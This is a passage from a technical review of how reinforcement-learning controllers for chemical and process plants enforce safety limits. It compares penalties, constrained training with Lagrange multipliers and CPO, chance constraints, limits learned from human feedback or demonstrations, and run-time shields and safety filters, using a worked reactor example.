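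The theorem applies only to limits the plant must never cross. Massiani and colleagues show why with a controller that has two actions, a safe one with no reward and a rewarded one that leads to failure. The risk limit allows the rewarded action 10% of the time. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so no penalty makes taking the rewarded action 10% of the time the single best policy.

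Many popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, add a bonus for choosing actions at random, which helps the policy explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that no finite penalty is exact with this bonus, because the best policy keeps some probability on every action, including unsafe ones. A larger penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe, and engineers often deploy that action. The required penalty grows with the bonus.

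The bonus can also act like a back-off. Few safe actions remain near a limit, so a policy rewarded for keeping more safe actions available stays further away. On a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 90° of upright, larger bonuses made the policy hold the pendulum closer to upright and withstand stronger disturbances. On a simulated hopping robot, large bonuses led some policies to stand still.

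### Pricing the reactor's limit

The theorem does not cover the reactor, which has random disturbances, but the effect can be calculated directly. The controller sets the heater so that the predicted temperature is m, and the disturbance then shifts the actual temperature by up to 1 °C in either direction. For m between 99 and 101 °C, the share of minutes above the limit is (m − 99)/2, and the average excess, counting minutes below the limit as zero, is (m − 99)²/4.

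With a proportional penalty of c pounds per degree, the policy maximises

(m − 90) − c(m − 99)²/4

With a penalty of c, the best target is m = 99 + 2/c, which puts the reactor above 100 °C in 1/c of all minutes. A penalty of 10 gives a target of 99.2 °C and violations in 10% of minutes, while a penalty of 100 lowers the target to 99.02 °C and violations to 1% of minutes. No finite penalty eliminates violations, because a target just above 99 °C causes only rare, tiny violations but increases earnings every minute.

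Training derives the policy's back-off from the simulated disturbances, whereas the MPC engineer had to work out the back-off and declare 99 °C. But its size depends on the product price. If the price doubles and the designer retrains with the same c, the target becomes 99 + 4/c and the violations double. Below c = 2, the temperature climbs to 150 °C, as it does in MPC when a linear slack weight is too small.

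A lump sum of K pounds for each minute above the limit behaves differently, because even a slight rise above 99 °C risks the full charge. If K is large enough, the best target is exactly 99 °C and violations disappear. The alternative is to run at 150 °C and pay the charge every minute, which earns 60 − K pounds. That beats the 9 pounds earned at 99 °C unless K exceeds 51. At double the price, 150 °C earns 120 − K pounds and 99 °C earns 18, so K must exceed 102. A lump sum of 60 pounds therefore prevents violations at the normal price, but a controller retrained at double the price keeps the reactor at 150 °C.

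| Penalty | Normal price: target, share above limit | Retrained at double price |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 1.5 per degree | 100.3 °C, 67% | 150 °C, 100% |
| Proportional, 10 per degree | 99.2 °C, 10% | 99.4 °C, 20% |
| Proportional, 100 per degree | 99.02 °C, 1% | 99.04 °C, 2% |
| Squared, weight 50 | 99.2 °C, 10% | 99.3 °C, 14% |
| Lump sum of 60 | 99 °C, none | 150 °C, 100% |
| Lump sum of 110 | 99 °C, none | 99 °C, none |
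| End of episode, γ = 0.99 | 99 °C, none | 99 °C, none |

Ending the episode works at both prices because the penalty is lost earnings, which double along with the gain from violating the limit. As in MPC, the squared penalty always prevents temperature runaway, but making violations ten times rarer takes a weight 100 times as large.

A lump sum that is too small can also go unnoticed. With K = 40, running at 150 °C earns 20 pounds a minute after the penalty, more than the 9 pounds at 99 °C, but every temperature between 99 °C and 139 °C earns less than 9. A training run that never heated the reactor past 139 °C would settle at 99 °C, and the policy would pass its tests. A later run with the same reward but wider exploration could find the hotter, more profitable policy.

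### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues object to using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. With a fixed penalty, training minimises the weighted sum f + c·g, where f is the objective, g is the quantity under a limit and c is a fixed weight. The first of their three objections is that sometimes no value of c gives the right answer.

In one example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Cos x falls as x rises, so the answer is the largest permitted x, which is π/6. The weighted sum is cos x + c·sin x. Its graph bends downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is always at one end, and no weight c gives π/6. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is zero but cos x is at its largest.

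They also object that tuning the penalty weight takes repeated training runs. They needed seven full runs to find a weight that produced a network with half its parameters at zero. On a classification task with a required average probability of 70%, they tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none matched the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training met the target with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight.

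They also object that a weighted sum doesn't state the required level, so nobody can check the result against it. Lowering the penalty weight c relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which g exceeds its limit, from their objections. This exemption matters for process control because all the penalties in the air separation and reactor rewards are of this kind. The objections therefore need testing again.

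The problem in the cosine example disappears if the penalty is c times the excess of sin x over 0.5, because pushing sin x below the limit then earns no reward. The best answer is π/6 for every c above √3, or about 1.73, which matches the finite thresholds of Massiani and colleagues.

The tuning objection still applies wherever disturbances matter. In the cosine problem, every weight above the threshold gives the same answer, so a designer can err on the high side. In the reactor, each proportional weight gives a different rate of violations. The formula 1/c makes tuning easy in the reactor example, but on a real plant the designer must train a policy, measure its violations, change the weight and train again. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that, without careful tuning, penalty methods produce policies that are either too cautious or keep breaking their limits.

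The reactor's reward contains the 100 °C limit, and anyone with the training code can read it. But that number does not determine how well the policy keeps to the limit. Lowering the penalty c from 100 to 50 doubles the time above 100 °C without changing the stated limit, so an engineer who reads only the limit would miss the change.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences, and some plant limits are soft preferences. One example is the end-of-day tank level in the air separation study, which Bloor and colleagues call artificial because the best level depends on the next day's prices and demand. A penalty suits that target much better than it suits the pressure at which a vessel fails.

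### Limits learned from preferences

All these methods require someone to write the penalty down. Where that is difficult, designers can learn the reward from people's judgements. An expert picks the better of two short recordings of the plant. A neural network then learns to score each moment so that the preferred recordings tend to have higher totals, and these scores become the reward for training the controller. Developers of language models use the same technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

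In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) used human feedback to improve a controller for a simulated penicillin reactor. The biomass concentration had to stay at or below 3.7 mol per litre so that the microorganisms would have enough oxygen. The researchers first trained a network to imitate an MPC, deliberately using too little data, and then improved it with the feedback. They collected 2,133 comparisons of ten-minute recordings. After watching how the expert judged, they automated the clearest rules, including one that preferred a recording that stayed within the biomass limit over one that broke it.

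The researchers labeled the data using a known numerical limit, but the learned reward did not show clearly where that limit was. A label records only that a violation happened somewhere in ten minutes, so the network may also mark down the good minutes around it. When both recordings broke the limit, the rule rated them equal, even if one exceeded it by much more than the other. Five-minute recordings located the limit better but led to less productive policies. With 20-minute recordings, the network learned to assign reward to biomass for its future output, which blurred the limit again.

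The researchers trained 25 policies with each reward and reported results for the best three, testing each for 150 minutes from each of 100 starting points. With ten-minute recordings, none of the three broke the limit. With 20-minute recordings, two of the three did, for 171 and 283 of the 15,000 simulated minutes. A hand-written reward with a penalty factor of 20 also produced three policies without violations. The best policy without violations came from a hybrid reward, in which the network added the expert's other preferences to the hand-written penalty. It scored an average of 110, against 109 for the best policy from the hand-written reward, 107 for the best from ten-minute preferences alone and 116 for the original MPC.

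Gerold and colleagues also tried adjusting the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. The best of these policies scored 112 but broke the limit during 1,857 minutes, and another did so during 4,376. The violations were small, averaging at most 0.022 mol per litre, because the policies settled just above the limit. To remove them, the researchers would have to change the labels or the training and then retest the policy. The hybrid's success suggests that it makes sense for engineers to write down the limits they know and use human judgement for the rest.

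### Limits learned from demonstrations

Plants also hold years of records of skilled operators at work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define their subject as using demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that experts obey. The method starts from a known reward and looks for behaviour that would have earned more of it but that the expert avoided. If an operator could have earned a higher reward by running the reactor hotter and never did, the algorithm infers a constraint against the higher temperatures.

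This reasoning assumes that the expert maximises the reward perfectly. An operator who stays 3 °C below the limit out of habit produces the same data as one whose limit is 3 °C lower, so the learned limit can include the operator's own margin.

Even a perfect expert's demonstrations may not reveal the limit itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, learning constraints from demonstrations recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable. A safe expert avoids those states as carefully as failure, so the demonstrations cannot separate the two. In a test with a simulated vehicle steering round an obstacle, the learned forbidden region was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one, although the obstacle was the same.

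In the reactor the two sets are the same, because from any temperature up to 100 °C the heater can cool fast enough to prevent a violation. If cooling took several minutes to act, operators would have to respond earlier, and the algorithm might learn to forbid 97 °C when the temperature was rising quickly. That rule would depend on the cooling system as well as the vessel, so it would be needlessly strict after engineers fitted a faster valve. Qadri and colleagues show that applying an exact learned constraint to a system with different dynamics usually leads to excess caution. It can also leave no policy that satisfies the constraint.

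Demonstrations can be used to learn either a penalty in the reward or an explicit limit. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a correction to the reward with learning a separate cost function that a policy must keep under a threshold. The correction is easier to learn, because in the paper's bounds the separate cost function needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data, which is 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.99. But a change in the reward or in the plant's dynamics can cancel the correction and make the resulting policy unsafe, a problem that a separate cost function largely avoids. The reactor's lump-sum penalty of 60 pounds fails in this way when the product price doubles.

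## Constraining the training problem

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess which penalty weight will produce an acceptable level of violations. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies that level and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

### A reward and separate budgets

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the setting of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the constrained version by adding cost functions C₁ to Cₘ and limits d₁ to dₘ. Each cost function assigns a number to every step, as the reward does. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

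J(π), subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here J(π) is the expected total reward and J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, both discounted by γ at every step. For a temperature limit of 100 °C, the cost could be 1 for each minute above the limit, or the number of degrees above it.

The temperature limit now involves two numbers, the 100 °C inside the cost function and the budget d. Unlike a penalty weight, the budget can be tested by running the policy, adding up the cost and comparing the total with d. This answers the complaint of Ramirez and colleagues that a weighted sum never specifies the required level. Discounting makes the comparison harder to interpret, though, because at γ = 0.99 per minute, a violation seven and a half hours into a run counts about 1% as much as one at the start. Some researchers constrain the average cost per step instead, as do the reactor calculations below.

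### Letting training find the price

The most common algorithm attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to the cost and repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its cost, J_C.
3. Change λ to λ + η(J_C − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

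The weight on cost, λ, rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is under it. The algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues uses a typical set of three networks. One chooses actions, the reward critic predicts the future reward from each state, and the cost critic predicts the future cost. The algorithm compares a critic's prediction with what followed an action to tell whether that action was better or worse than the policy's usual choice. Because reward and cost have separate critics, changing λ affects only how the algorithm weighs their predictions.

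Suppose the designer caps the reactor's average excess over 100 °C at 0.0025 °C. As with a fixed penalty, the best target for a given multiplier λ is 99 + 2/λ, which makes the average excess 1/λ². This meets the cap when λ is 20 and the target is 99.1 °C. The reactor is then above its limit in 5% of minutes, by at most 0.1 °C, and earns 9.10 pounds a minute. If the product price doubles, the multiplier rises to 40 and the target stays at 99.1 °C. With a fixed penalty, the reactor would exceed its limit twice as often after the price change.

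λ can be slow to converge. With η = 1 and λ starting at zero, the first policy heats the reactor to 150 °C, and the excess raises λ to 50 in one update. The target then drops to 99.04 °C, well within budget. But the unused budget is only about 0.002 °C, so each update lowers λ by about 0.002, and reaching 21 takes some 23,000 updates. With a step size a hundredth as large, λ approaches 20 from below, and every policy along the way exceeds the budget. A designer can rescale the cost to reduce these problems, but λ always responds to violations that have already happened.

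Achiam and colleagues saw the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay inside a safe zone. The robot kept its constraint cost roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th iteration. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Belouadah and colleagues add a second term to the multiplier that applies only while the policy exceeds the limit. The term grows with the size of the violation and shrinks where a small change in the network would change the cost sharply, since a strong correction there would overshoot. Because the term is zero once the policy meets the limit, it does not change which policies count as solutions.

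### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), proposed by Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It collects runs from the current policy and uses them to estimate how the reward and the cost would change if the policy changed slightly. It then picks the policy with the best estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget and whose action probabilities stay within a distance δ of the current ones (the trust region). If the trust region contains no policy within budget, the update only reduces the cost. A final check shortens the step if the estimates prove inaccurate.

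The trust region is needed because the estimates come only from the current policy's data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, explains that the estimates match the true quantities in value and slope at the current policy but may not match them further away.

CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

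The quantity ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. For long-running processes, this bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 times ε. If each bad minute costs 1, no policy can accumulate a discounted cost above 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy once ε exceeds about 0.07.

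Achiam and colleagues therefore use a safety margin as well. They add a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, so the cost rises before a violation occurs. This is a form of back-off, and in their robot tests it made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error.

### When the right price exists

In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, no weight on the constrained quantity gave the right answer. A search for the best multiplier could fail in the same way. The duality gap measures this failure as the difference between the best bound that the penalized problem gives and the best value that any policy within the limits can achieve.

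In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that CMDPs have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). Their proof describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy with those shares, and its reward and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward therefore varies with the limits along a curve that never bends upwards, and for such curves the gap is zero.

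The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can come within ε of any policy, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues concede that the usual networks do not meet this assumption, because they output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance. Their convergence proof also assumes that step 1 of the algorithm always finds nearly the best policy for the current penalty weight.

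Slater's condition excludes a budget of zero, the limit a plant engineer would most like to set, because no policy can do better than meet it exactly. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and some policy beats the limit by a margin θ, the multiplier is at most 1/θ. This upper bound grows indefinitely as the margin shrinks to zero. In the reactor, the multiplier itself is 1/√d, which also grows without bound as the budget d approaches zero.

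The duality gap can be positive when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a probability in the model is known only to within a range. The gap is positive in this example, and it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. This makes the theorem less useful for process plants, where model error is one of the main reasons for wanting a guarantee.

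### A task that no price can solve

Even with no duality gap and the right multiplier, training may produce a policy that breaks the limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a machine that monitors two regions and has three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0.

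The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step between the two available moves, which gives each state a third of the time. Now put prices on the requirements, so that a step in R0 earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂:

- If both prices are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half its time there.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the best policy stays in R1 forever. The same holds for R2 with the prices reversed.
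- If both prices are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The correct penalty weights are therefore 1 and 1, and they give no information about what to do. The duality theorem still holds, because it equates the best values of the two problems. It does not guarantee that a policy that is best at the correct weights will meet the limits.

When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the algorithm, its policy kept switching between always leaving R1 and always staying there. Neither is acceptable, although the time in R1 averaged the required third over the whole run. An engineer would normally stop the training and keep the last policy, but here that gives a controller that fails. The delay was also long in a version that improved the policy by small steps. λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, and the policy changed its behaviour about 8,000 runs later.

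Their remedy is to make the multipliers inputs to the policy and to keep updating them after training. During training, the policy learns how to act for any multiplier values. In operation, a simple calculation raises the multiplier for any requirement that is not being met, and the policy adjusts its actions. Each multiplier thus tracks the accumulated shortfall in its requirement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that every requirement then holds in the long run with probability one, and that the reward is nearly the best possible if η is small. In a larger test, a machine had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

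The same difficulty arises if the designer caps the share of minutes above 100 °C at 5%. The multiplier λ is then a flat charge for each such minute. The best policy jumps from 150 °C to 99 °C as the charge passes 51 pounds, so no charge produces a policy that spends 5% of minutes above 100 °C. If training stops while λ is slightly too low, the delivered controller holds the vessel at its physical maximum. If the controller took λ as an input, it would alternate between 150 °C and 99 °C and meet the cap on average.

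### Limits on a total and limits at every moment

That alternation would be a correct solution to the problem as the designer stated it. Five percent of a day is 72 minutes, in which the controller can heat the reactor to 150 °C for 25 minutes, hold it there for 22 and cool it for 25. If it holds 99 °C for the rest of the day, it earns an average of about 10.7 pounds a minute, compared with 9.1 at a steady 99.1 °C, which is also above the limit in 5% of minutes. Saving the allowance for one 12-hour excursion every ten days raises the average to about 11.5 pounds a minute, because a smaller share of the allowance is spent on heating and cooling.

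A cap on the average excess discourages such excursions, since a very hot minute uses far more of the allowance than a slightly hot one. The cap of 0.0025 °C allows 3.6 degree-minutes a day, less than a single minute at 104 °C uses. But the cap does not forbid excursions, because a year's allowance is 1,314 degree-minutes and one quick rise to 150 °C and back uses about 1,225. The best policy avoids this excursion only because spreading the same allowance thinly over the year earns about 40 times as much. A different earnings formula could make the excursion worthwhile.

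Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, distinguish several stricter requirements on the total cost of a run. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run exceeds its budget. Tail-risk measures also account for how costly the worst runs are. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. Jiang and colleagues use a related measure, the expected amount by which a run exceeds its budget. A worst-case constraint requires every run to stay within budget.

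The method adds the accumulated cost to the state, so that the policy can depend on the remaining budget, and penalises only runs that exceed the budget. An infinite penalty gives the worst-case constraint. A finite penalty is enough for a chance constraint, but the penalty given by the theorem is inversely proportional to the permitted probability of exceeding the budget.

A policy can meet its limit on average and still exceed it in many runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards with a cost budget of 25 per run. When they constrained the expected cost, the policy met the limit with an average of 24.4, but 36% of runs exceeded the budget, and those runs averaged 46. When they instead constrained the expected excess over the budget, 9% of runs exceeded it, averaging 31, and the reward fell by only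 2%. Requiring an expected excess of zero again leaves no slack, so they allow a small tolerance.

They also make the budget an input to the policy and train the policy on a range of budgets. An engineer can then tighten the limit by entering a smaller number, as with MPC, as long as it is within the training range. However, the budget still covers the whole run, and the definition of a hazard stays fixed.

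Requirements on single steps are closer to the constraints used in MPC. The chance constraint in the survey by Bloor and colleagues applies to each step, but its probability is an average over runs. A 5% allowance would therefore permit a policy that picks one run in 20 at random and keeps the reactor at 150 °C throughout it. To rule this out, the designer has to limit the risk of a violation at the next step from whatever state the plant is in. Small risks per step also add up. At 0.1% per minute, 76% of the reactor's days would contain at least one violation. Some researchers therefore use a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation during the whole run.

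The reactor's best policy depends heavily on which of these the designer chooses:

| Limit in the training problem | Best behaviour | Highest temperature | Pounds per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess at most 0.0025 °C | target of 99.1 °C | 100.1 °C | 9.1 |
| At most 5% of each day's minutes above 100 °C | one 72-minute excursion a day | 150 °C | 10.7 |
| At most 5% of minutes over ten days | one 12-hour excursion | 150 °C | 11.5 |
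| At most 5% risk in the next minute, from every state | target of 99.1 °C | 100.1 °C | 9.1 |
| No violation under any disturbance | target of 99 °C | 100 °C | 9.0 |

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) adds per-step limits to a trust-region method and aims to satisfy them with high probability. As with CPO, the practical version departs from the theory because the theoretically correct updates are often too small to be useful. The algorithm instead takes larger steps within a trust region, checks each one, and uses a recovery update when no step meets the limits.

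### Violations before training is finished

A guarantee about the final policy does not cover the policies that precede it during training. Achiam and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian method requires only the policy at convergence to satisfy the constraints. CPO is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the constraint limits.

Zhou and colleagues compare two ways to count constraint violations during training. The first adds up the violations over all training runs but lets runs under budget offset those over budget. The second counts only the runs over budget. If a learner alternates between a policy one unit over budget and one a unit under, its violation is zero by the first count but keeps growing by the second for as long as it trains.

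Zhou and colleagues also distinguish the policy the algorithm returns from the one it executes, which includes random exploratory actions. For the returned policies, their bound on the cancelling count grows with the square root of the number of training rounds, so 100 times as many rounds allow 10 times as much violation. For the executed policies, the bound grows with the three-quarter power, so the same increase allows about 32 times as much. They add that neither bound guarantees that any individual training run is safe.

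Constraint violations during training do no damage if all the training happens in a simulator, but they matter when the controller keeps learning on the real plant.

### An early attempt in process control

In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues argued that penalties and CMDPs were inadequate for chemical processes because both satisfy constraints only on average. They aimed for a joint chance constraint, which requires a whole batch to stay within all its limits with a stated probability.

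Their method extends Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Pan and colleagues train a further network for each limit. It predicts the worst violation that will occur at any later time in the batch if the controller takes that action now. They compare this with a car approaching a wall: the driver has to brake long before the limit is reached, so a prediction for the next step alone would come too late. At each step the controller searches for the action with the highest predicted reward for which

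predicted worst violation + back-off ≤ 0

Once the networks are trained, the researchers simulate 1,000 batches with random disturbances and measure the share that break a limit. A root-finding routine then adjusts the back-offs to find the smallest ones for which that share matches the permitted probability.

The method was tested on two simulated processes. In the first, a cyanobacterium makes the blue pigment phycocyanin over 240 hours. Every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg per litre, and the ratio of phycocyanin to biomass below 11 mg per gram. The permitted probability of a violation is 1% per batch.

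The second process is a reactor that turns one chemical into another through a heat-releasing and then a heat-absorbing reaction. A batch takes four hours, and the controller sets the feed rate and the cooling jacket temperature every 24 minutes. The reactor temperature must stay below 420 K for safety, and the volume below 800 litres. Pan and colleagues found these limits harder to meet and permitted violations in 10% of batches. They also ran a nonlinear MPC on both processes for comparison.

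| Controller | Pigment: batches in violation | Pigment: product | Reactor: batches in violation | Reactor: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| Learned, without back-offs | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

On the pigment process, the back-offs prevented nearly all violations and reduced the amount of product by less than 2%. On the reactor, they reduced it by 22%, and the reactor still overheated in 9% of batches. A plant running such batches back to back would exceed its safety limit about once every two days.

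Pan and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that their method handles constraints better than MPC, which they say satisfies limits only on average. Their MPC used the average values of the uncertain parameters and had no back-offs, so it aimed directly at its limits, like the MPC that is given a limit of 100 °C in the one-temperature reactor and exceeds it half the time. Without back-offs, the learned controller did little better, and on the pigment process it did worse. The improvement came from the back-offs, which can also be added to MPC. A fair test would have tuned both controllers' back-offs on the same simulated batches.

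Unlike penalties, this design lets engineers adjust the constraint in the running controller. The back-off is in the same units as the limit, so adding 2 K to the temperature back-off makes the controller behave as if the limit were 418 K, without retraining, as long as the network predicts violations accurately there. Like MPC, the controller must run a search at every step, although its search took 0.03 seconds against 0.4 for the MPC. The stated probability depends entirely on the simulator, since the researchers chose the back-offs to suit its disturbances.

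Later work suggests that the problem remains open. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning struggles with hard constraints and needs more data than chemical plants can supply. Plants often run batches by recipe, a series of ramps and constant settings that each last until some condition is met. To address these problems, the paper has the algorithm adjust the recipe instead of choosing every action freely.

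## Checking every action before it reaches the plant

Constrained training mainly controls the finished policy's average violations, but process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, including during learning, according to the survey by Bloor and colleagues. A run-time check is meant to meet this need. A separate component checks each action the policy proposes against the limits and a model of the plant, then passes it on or replaces it.

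Checking each action is attractive because the check can be much simpler than the policy. Finding the cheapest way to run a plant may take a large neural network, but whether one more minute of heating could overheat a vessel depends on only a few quantities. If the check is correct, the limit holds even when the policy is badly trained or newly retrained, and nobody has to understand the network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) made this argument for a type of check called a shield.

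### Shields

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water storage tank. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way not known in advance, so the policy has to learn which levels keep energy use low. It controls only the inlet valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

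Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield before any learning starts:

1. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. With G for "always" and X for "one second later", the overflow rule is G(level < 100). The wear rule for closing is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), so a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds.
2. They write an abstract model of the tank, which here consists of the possible flows. It leaves out the heater, because no rule depends on it.
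3. They combine the two into a game. The controller picks valve positions, the tank picks any flows that the model allows, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The game has 602 states. A standard algorithm finds those from which the controller can avoid losing forever, which are the safe set of the abstract tank.
4. For each of those states, they list the valve positions that keep the game in the safe set whatever the tank does next. This table of allowed actions is the shield.

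The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, so checking only when the tank is nearly full would be too late. When the water is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Computing the shield took less than a second.

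A shield can act before the policy chooses, by restricting it to safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer et al. (2024) call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Post-shielding also works on a policy that has already been trained without the shield. The policy can submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

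Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rules and interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a broken rule in some plant that fits the abstract model. Both results depend on the model. If the real tank does something the model excludes, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. For example, if the inlet can really deliver 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and flood the tank.

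### Safe sets and small corrections

A table suits a valve that is either open or closed, but for heaters and pumps with a continuous range, engineers more often use safety filters, which work directly on the plant's variables. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can always keep the plant in the safe set, and a rule for intervening when the monitor flags an action as unsafe.

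In the one-temperature reactor, the monitor allows a move u only if T + u is at most 99 °C, the same backed-off limit that the MPC needed. As with the MPC, a permitted move always exists and the temperature never exceeds 100 °C, but the monitor guarantees this for any policy, including one that always selects full heat. Engineers can also change the limit by editing one number, without retraining the policy.

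Earnings depend on how the filter corrects unsafe actions. If the policy always outputs 2 °C of heating, a filter that makes the smallest correction reduces each action to the value that brings T + u to 99 °C. The reactor then averages 99 °C and earns 9 pounds a minute, as much as the MPC with the declared limit of 99 °C. A cruder filter switches to full cooling whenever it rejects an action, so the reactor alternates between full heating and full cooling, averages 97 °C and earns 7 pounds a minute. Wang and colleagues warn of this chattering in filters that switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe set.

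In the reactor, every temperature up to the limit is safe, because the heater is strong enough and acts at once. This would no longer be true if heater moves took effect a minute late. At 98.5 °C, with a heating move of 1 °C already on its way, the reactor would be within its limit, but the next temperature could be 100.5 °C and no new move could prevent it. The filter would have to count the pending move and allow for two disturbances, by keeping the sum of the temperature, the pending move and the new move at or below 98 °C. The delay would cost a pound a minute.

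For plants described by equations, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set. For each state, it calculates how small the plant's margin to the limit would get if the controller acted as well as possible from then on. The safe set consists of the states where this margin is zero or more.

A control barrier function is usually cheaper to obtain. It is a function b that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the condition that a filter enforces at each step, which in its simplest form is

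b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(present state)

with α between 0 and 1. The plant may use up at most a share α of its remaining margin in one step, so it slows down as it approaches the edge. The filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition.

For the reactor, b can be 100 − T. With an allowance for the worst disturbance, the condition becomes u ≤ α(100 − T) − 1. With α = 1, this is the same filter as before. With α = 0.5, the policy that always outputs full heat averages 98 °C and earns a pound a minute less, but the heater's typical move is about 40% smaller. Schoellig and colleagues note that finding b is generally hard for nonlinear plants and that the result usually covers only part of the largest safe set. Wang and colleagues add that actuator limits complicate the design, because b is valid only if the valves and heaters can meet the condition everywhere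 in the set.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set. At each step, an optimiser searches for a sequence of moves that stays within every limit and ends in a small terminal set, where a simple known controller can keep the plant there. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first move is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The filter applies that first move, which is the proposal itself if a valid sequence starts with it.

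This is MPC with a different objective. The model, the limits and the terminal set are the same, but the optimiser minimises the distance from the policy's proposed action and leaves the economics to the policy. Nikolaou's proof that a plan will always exist also applies, and robust versions tighten the limits as robust MPC does.

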